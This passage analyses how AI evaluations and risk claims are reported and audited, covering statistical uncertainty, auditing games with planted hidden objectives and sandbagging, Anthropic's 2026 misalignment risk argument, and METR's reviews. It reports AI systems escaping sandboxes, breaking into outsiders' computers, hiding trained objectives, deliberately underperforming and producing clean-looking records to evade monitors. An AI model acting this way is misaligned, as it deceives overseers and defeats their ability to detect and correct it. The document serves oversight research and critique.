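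McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM reporting checklist (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025) because developers' reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to compare three developers' reports from spring 2025. The current version covers only tests of chemical and biological capabilities, so it has no criteria specific to time horizons or misbehaviour rates.

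In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as voluntary. The guide covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with research on the reliability of AI agents, which an average score doesn't reveal.

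Keller and colleagues' report on statistical models comes closer to a complete statement. Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* explains that common practice relies on unstated assumptions and confuses different measures of performance. For example, it confuses accuracy on a fixed set of questions with accuracy on all questions of that kind, the distinction that widened the interval for 84 passes from 5 points to 17. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of the report, recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions and sometimes report more than one. These steps cover the measurement model and the statistical uncertainty very well, but no statistical analysis of benchmark answers can show whether the benchmark measures a dangerous capability or whether the system would behave the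 same way in use.

Other official documents do not yet cover much of this. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results, red-teaming and tests of AI agents from its scope. In a report on a pilot evaluation, NIST says it is still developing ways to capture measurement uncertainty and propagate it into the final scores.

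The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is strongest on the last part of a complete statement. Developers that sign its safety chapter must tell regulators why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin they have, and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. But they may express the risk in words such as "moderate", without an interval, and the public may see only a summary.

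Existing guidance covers results under alternative measurement models the least. Developers could report these results without waiting for a new standard, because for many scores they only need to rerun an analysis on data they already have.

### Whether anyone reads complete statements

One objection is that nobody will read a nine-part statement in full, that journalists will just quote "12 hours", and that such a statement may even help a developer bury an awkward fact. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes a case that supports this objection. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "Medium" in its system card, then explained below the rating that written persuasion had only "marginally" crossed the threshold from low risk and that voice persuasion had stayed low. Samadi suggests that people may repeat the category more readily than the qualification.

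The objection is right about most readers, but a complete statement can be useful even with very few. A handful of people refitted METR's curve, so anyone can now learn that the 12 hours might be seven. Some readers also use these reports to make decisions. When NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft framework for AI evaluation in August 2026, it specifically invited people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists. A fixed list of parts also makes omissions harder to hide, because a developer who hasn't tested any alternatives has to say so or leave a visible gap.

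Public documents have to compress, as Samadi accepts, and compression is acceptable if readers can reconstruct the main steps from the test to the judgement about risk. The short version should therefore link to the complete one and keep the qualification that matters most. For the three examples, the short versions could be:

- "Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of roughly 5 to 12 hours on software tasks that a program can check, depending on how one fits the data."
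- "The system escaped in 3.1% of sandbox tests, which it often suspected were tests. Its rate in ordinary use is unknown."
- "The system scored 20%, and we consider 50% dangerous, but better tools have tripled such scores before."

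## How to audit a claim that depends on a model

A developer can state a claim completely and still get it wrong, by miscounting the passes, choosing a flattering curve or overlooking an assumption. An audit is someone else's attempt to find such mistakes. It makes sense to start with the observed results and work up to the conclusion about safety, because checking the curve is pointless if the counts behind it are wrong.

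### Repeating the tests and refitting the results

The auditor begins by reproducing the observed results. The easiest way is to recount the passes from the stored logs. Regrading the logs with a different grader takes more work, and running the AI system again usually takes the most. These checks catch missing runs, broken tools and grading errors, and sometimes problems nobody was looking for. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in that staff noticed only while gathering transcripts for METR.

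A repeated evaluation will rarely match the first exactly. If the developer counted 84 passes in 100 runs and the auditor counts 78, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time, assuming independent runs. A count of 60 would need an explanation. But comparing the counts won't reveal an error that affects both evaluations equally, such as a lenient grader's.

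Refitting the results under other measurement models shows how much the answer depends on the choice of model, as it did for the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Refitting can't reveal a mistake in the data that all the fits use.

An auditor can choose between measurement models by fitting each one to part of the data and checking which best predicts the rest. Holding back single tries is a weak test. If a system makes ten tries at each task, nine of them are a good guide to the tenth, so a measurement model can predict single tries well and still fail on new tasks. Holding back whole groups of related tasks is a better test, and predicting the next AI system's results is better still. None of these tests helps much with conditions that the data don't cover.

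In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. An auditor can ask the developer to restate such a claim as a testable prediction. For example, a developer who rates a risk "low" might agree that this means at most one serious incident every two years on average. The probability of three or more independent incidents in one year would then be at most about 1.4%, so if that happened, the developer would have to revise the rating.

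### Planting a property to see who finds it

Nobody knows the true strength of an AI system's hidden tendencies, so an auditor can't check an estimate against it. Researchers work around this by building systems with a hidden tendency they chose, then asking auditors to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a test of whether auditors could find an objective deliberately trained into a model. The researchers trained the model to do whatever it believed automated graders reward, including the graders' known quirks, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams that had its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, as a customer can, and did not find it. Four teams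 are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95% interval for three successes in four attempts is about 30% to 95%. The difference in access is more informative, because many outside evaluators have no more access than the fourth team had.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave AI agents the same problem in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). The agents found the objective in about 13% of single investigations, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

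Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five AI systems, some of which held back on tests, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the full performance of the systems that were holding back. But it sometimes improved ordinary systems too, so an improvement didn't prove that a system had been holding back.

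Two experiments from 2026 did better with narrower targets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' statistical checks detected nearly all the runs with a hidden instruction to be cautious, and Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking identified two of three planted motives.

A method that misses a planted tendency is unlikely to be reliable on a real one. Finding a planted tendency is weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because planted tendencies are often easier to find. The objective in Marks and colleagues' experiment came partly from documents in the training data, which the teams could search, but a tendency that arises by accident may not come from any such documents. Researchers can also plant only the tendencies they have thought of.

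### Settling the analysis in advance

*Preregistration* means writing down the analysis, and what would count as a bad result, before seeing any results. Like blinding in cosmology, it is meant to keep analysts from choosing an analysis because they like its result. Suppose an analyst can choose among 20 defensible analyses, each with a 5% chance of producing a reassuring result by luck. If the analyses were independent, at least one would produce a reassuring result 64% of the time. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above the 5% that someone reading only the published analysis would assume.

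An auditor should also check whether thresholds have changed. Anthropic, for example, updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August 2026 Risk Reports. Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn more, but an auditor should compare the results with both the old and new thresholds, because a result that crossed the old one could fall just short of the new one.

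Preregistration stops people from choosing a method because they like the answer it gives, but it doesn't improve a bad method. A developer could register a test that every AI system passes, follow the plan exactly, and publish an uninformative result.

### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

The remaining step is to trace every assumption between the numbers and the safety conclusion. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a good place to try this, because its section on misalignment sets out the argument in eight numbered claims. The section mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased system, Model 2, as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic assesses whether a system with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways a system could do this,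 including by sabotaging safety research, planting back doors in code and copying itself to outside computers.

In simplified form, the argument adds up the expected harm from several kinds of misalignment, each of them a product:

expected harm = P(it exists) × (harm if nothing stops it) × P(safeguards fail)

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nothing stops it | Will safeguards fail? |
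|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Unlikely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat unlikely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Claim 4 treats this together with the harm | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Unlikely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways harm could happen, and Claim 8 is that nobody is likely to have caused misalignment on purpose.

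Only the "yes" in the first row rests mainly on observation. Anthropic has seen its systems misbehave, for example by breaking into outsiders' computers. Claims 2 and 5 combine observation with inference. Past misbehaviour caused limited harm, and staff can test monitors on staged misbehaviour, but both claims extend those results to cases nobody has seen. Claims 3, 4 and 6 can only be inferences because they are about misalignment that is unknown by definition. Claims 7 and 8 are judgements about what people might have overlooked or might want to do.

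Much of the table depends on Claim 1, which does not appear in it. Claim 1 is that Anthropic's systems are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. If this is true, a badly misaligned system would probably have left traces, so a clean record is good evidence against serious misalignment. That evidence is weaker if Claim 1 is false, because a misaligned system would try to produce a clean record.

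Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3. Earlier systems with similar training showed no severe misalignment. Systems deliberately trained to be misaligned were easy to spot. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a system that misbehaves only once it is in use. The company's *alignment assessment*, a large set of tests for bad behaviour, found nothing severe. Suppose each argument had a one-in-five chance of wrongly indicating safety if the system were misaligned. If the four were independent, all would fail in one case in 625. But, as with sandbagging, a 10% chance that the system could hide from every check would raise that to at least one in ten. The arguments from earlier systems and from the alignment assessment clearly depend on Claim 1, so the four arguments give much less protection than four independent ones would.

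Claim 5 also contains a chain. For the most common kind of threat, Anthropic argues that a misaligned system would probably make several attempts, that many would happen where monitors can see them, that staff would probably notice at least one, and that they could probably stop the harm. If "probably" means 80% at each link, given the links before it, all four links hold only 41% of the time. At 95%, they all hold 81% of the time. Without numbers, a reader can't tell which Anthropic means.

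Other parts of the report bear on these links. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments on several lapses. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored, which weakens the assumption that attempts happen where monitors can see them. In another, training put grading pressure on systems' written reasoning. This weakens Claim 1, because such pressure could teach a system to write harmless-looking reasoning.

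Anthropic acknowledges much of this and lists four limitations: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as systems grow, evaluation awareness may be more common than it appears, and misalignment confined to particular situations may be harder to find.

Anthropic's final risk rating was "low", up from "very low" in February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its AI systems. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attack during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. A risk rating should change in response to bad news, but neither label has a number, so outsiders can't tell how much the risk rose.

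### What METR concluded

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed this argument. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was "low", mainly because the systems' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

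People can check an observed quantity, such as the number of passes, by counting again. They can trust an inferred rating of "low" only if the methods would probably have given a different rating had the risk been high, so that is the most important thing to check. Suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion that the risk is high, and the methods return "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If the methods return "low" in only 25% of the cases where the risk is high, a "low" rating should reduce the suspicion to about 6%. If they return "low" in 80% of those cases, the suspicion should fall only to about 17%, and the reader has learned almost nothing from the rating even if every calculation in the report is correct.

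An obvious way to measure this is to plant tendencies in systems and check whether they are detected. Anthropic deliberately trained some systems to be misaligned, and they were easy to detect. But it became less confident in the argument after OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, because nobody had trained those systems to misbehave. A better test would plant subtler tendencies, put the systems through the whole rating process and count how often they were rated "low".

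Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR had reviewed similar arguments before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial report that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for possible later obligations. METR (2026) reviewed the argument for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and in May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that automated research posed little catastrophic risk.

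| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's opinion of the conclusion | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | Misaligned reasoning might be "instinctual" and go unnoticed |
| March 2026 | The same, for Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Evaluation awareness may have weakened the alignment assessment |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research is low | Accepted | The report did not adequately support it |
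| October 2026 | Misalignment risk from the July systems is low | Best guess was to agree | The methods might not detect a higher risk |

METR's opinion hardly changed over the year, but its reasons did. In March, METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic later discovered the January break-in, which involved an early version of the same system. The break-in happened during a test rather than in public use, so METR's statement was still correct, but the lack of known major incidents was less reassuring than it had seemed. By October, after several such incidents had become public, METR based its opinion mainly on the systems' limited abilities.

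The reviewers' access varied over this period. For the March review, METR (2026) used an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report, its own measurement of Opus 4.6's time horizon, and early results from unreleased tests. The October reviewers had only Anthropic's account, so they could trace its assumptions but not reproduce its results.

### An estimate of faster research

An argument that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be made again for each new system. If AI progress doubles in speed, a safety margin that used to last a year lasts six months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates how much progress has sped up at that company.

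METR had far more access for this work than for the October review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its systems' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

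The central number comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis could remove nearly all of the speed-up, even though the interval excludes values as low as 1.1. Including other developers' systems lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' systems.

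All these factors also depend on the assumption that equal steps on the index represent equal gains, which no benchmark result can show. METR's confidence therefore has to come partly from other evidence.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

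The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 matters for Anthropic's own policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A developer crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the increase. In August, Anthropic said it had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than before. In a filing shortly before its stock market launch, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

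The estimates don't establish whether the pace of progress has doubled, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes a factor of two. If only AI's contribution counts toward the threshold, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times the old one. METR also compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research by then, the current pace is more than 1.9 times the rate before that speedup. When a company's obligations depend on such a close call, it is sensible for the company to act as if it has crossed the threshold, because the threshold is meant to give early warning.

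### What readers can check

Because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, readers can check some parts of the argument much better than others.

| Part of the argument | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Benchmark results for released systems | Anthropic's scores for unreleased ones |
| Progress is about twice as fast | How far the factor moves under METR's other analyses | That METR tried the analyses that matter |
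| AI explains about 80% of the increase | Very little | METR's judgement of internal data and interviews |
| No bottleneck will soon slow progress | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis | METR's reading of it |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released systems alone also fit another explanation, in which Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Adding recent unreleased systems raised an earlier estimate of the factor from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation hard to maintain. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the part of the evidence that best separates the two explanations.

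Mowshowitz also infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore justify wider uncertainty and are weak evidence for any particular factor. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't steering towards the answer they got, which counts somewhat in the estimate's favour.

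A competitor, a regulator or a second evaluator could examine the hidden evidence under a confidentiality agreement and report whether they reached the same conclusion. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer be relying on a single organisation.

### Who checks the auditor

Anthropic changed the terms for such work in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, as the November assessment shows.

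Critics doubt that this amounts to oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic. It refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their systems, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

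METR has disclosed much of what the criticism rests on. It has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment and used the free access mostly for data analysis. METR can also say whether its findings depend on anything a company has redacted. The best reason to think this can work is Cotra's point that readers who see the evidence don't have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one.

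Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Cotra's answer is convincing where the evidence is public, but much less so for the November assessment, where most of the best evidence isn't public. Neither answer addresses METR's lack of authority. METR can write that a report is far from adequate, and Anthropic can release its next system anyway. Gyges is right about this, and only a law or an enforceable contract would change it.

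The reviews are mixed evidence about METR's independence. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" and wrote in November that the July systems had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, which an evaluator anxious to please would be unlikely to do. But METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in each of these reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR's methods may be unable to lead to a different answer, and the reviews alone aren't enough to tell which. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

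Anthropic could also test reviewers by giving them several versions of a risk report, one with a serious flaw planted in it, such as a missing set of transcripts or a monitor that catches far less than reported. The more often reviewers with METR's usual time and access found the flaw, the more weight their agreement with a real report would deserve.
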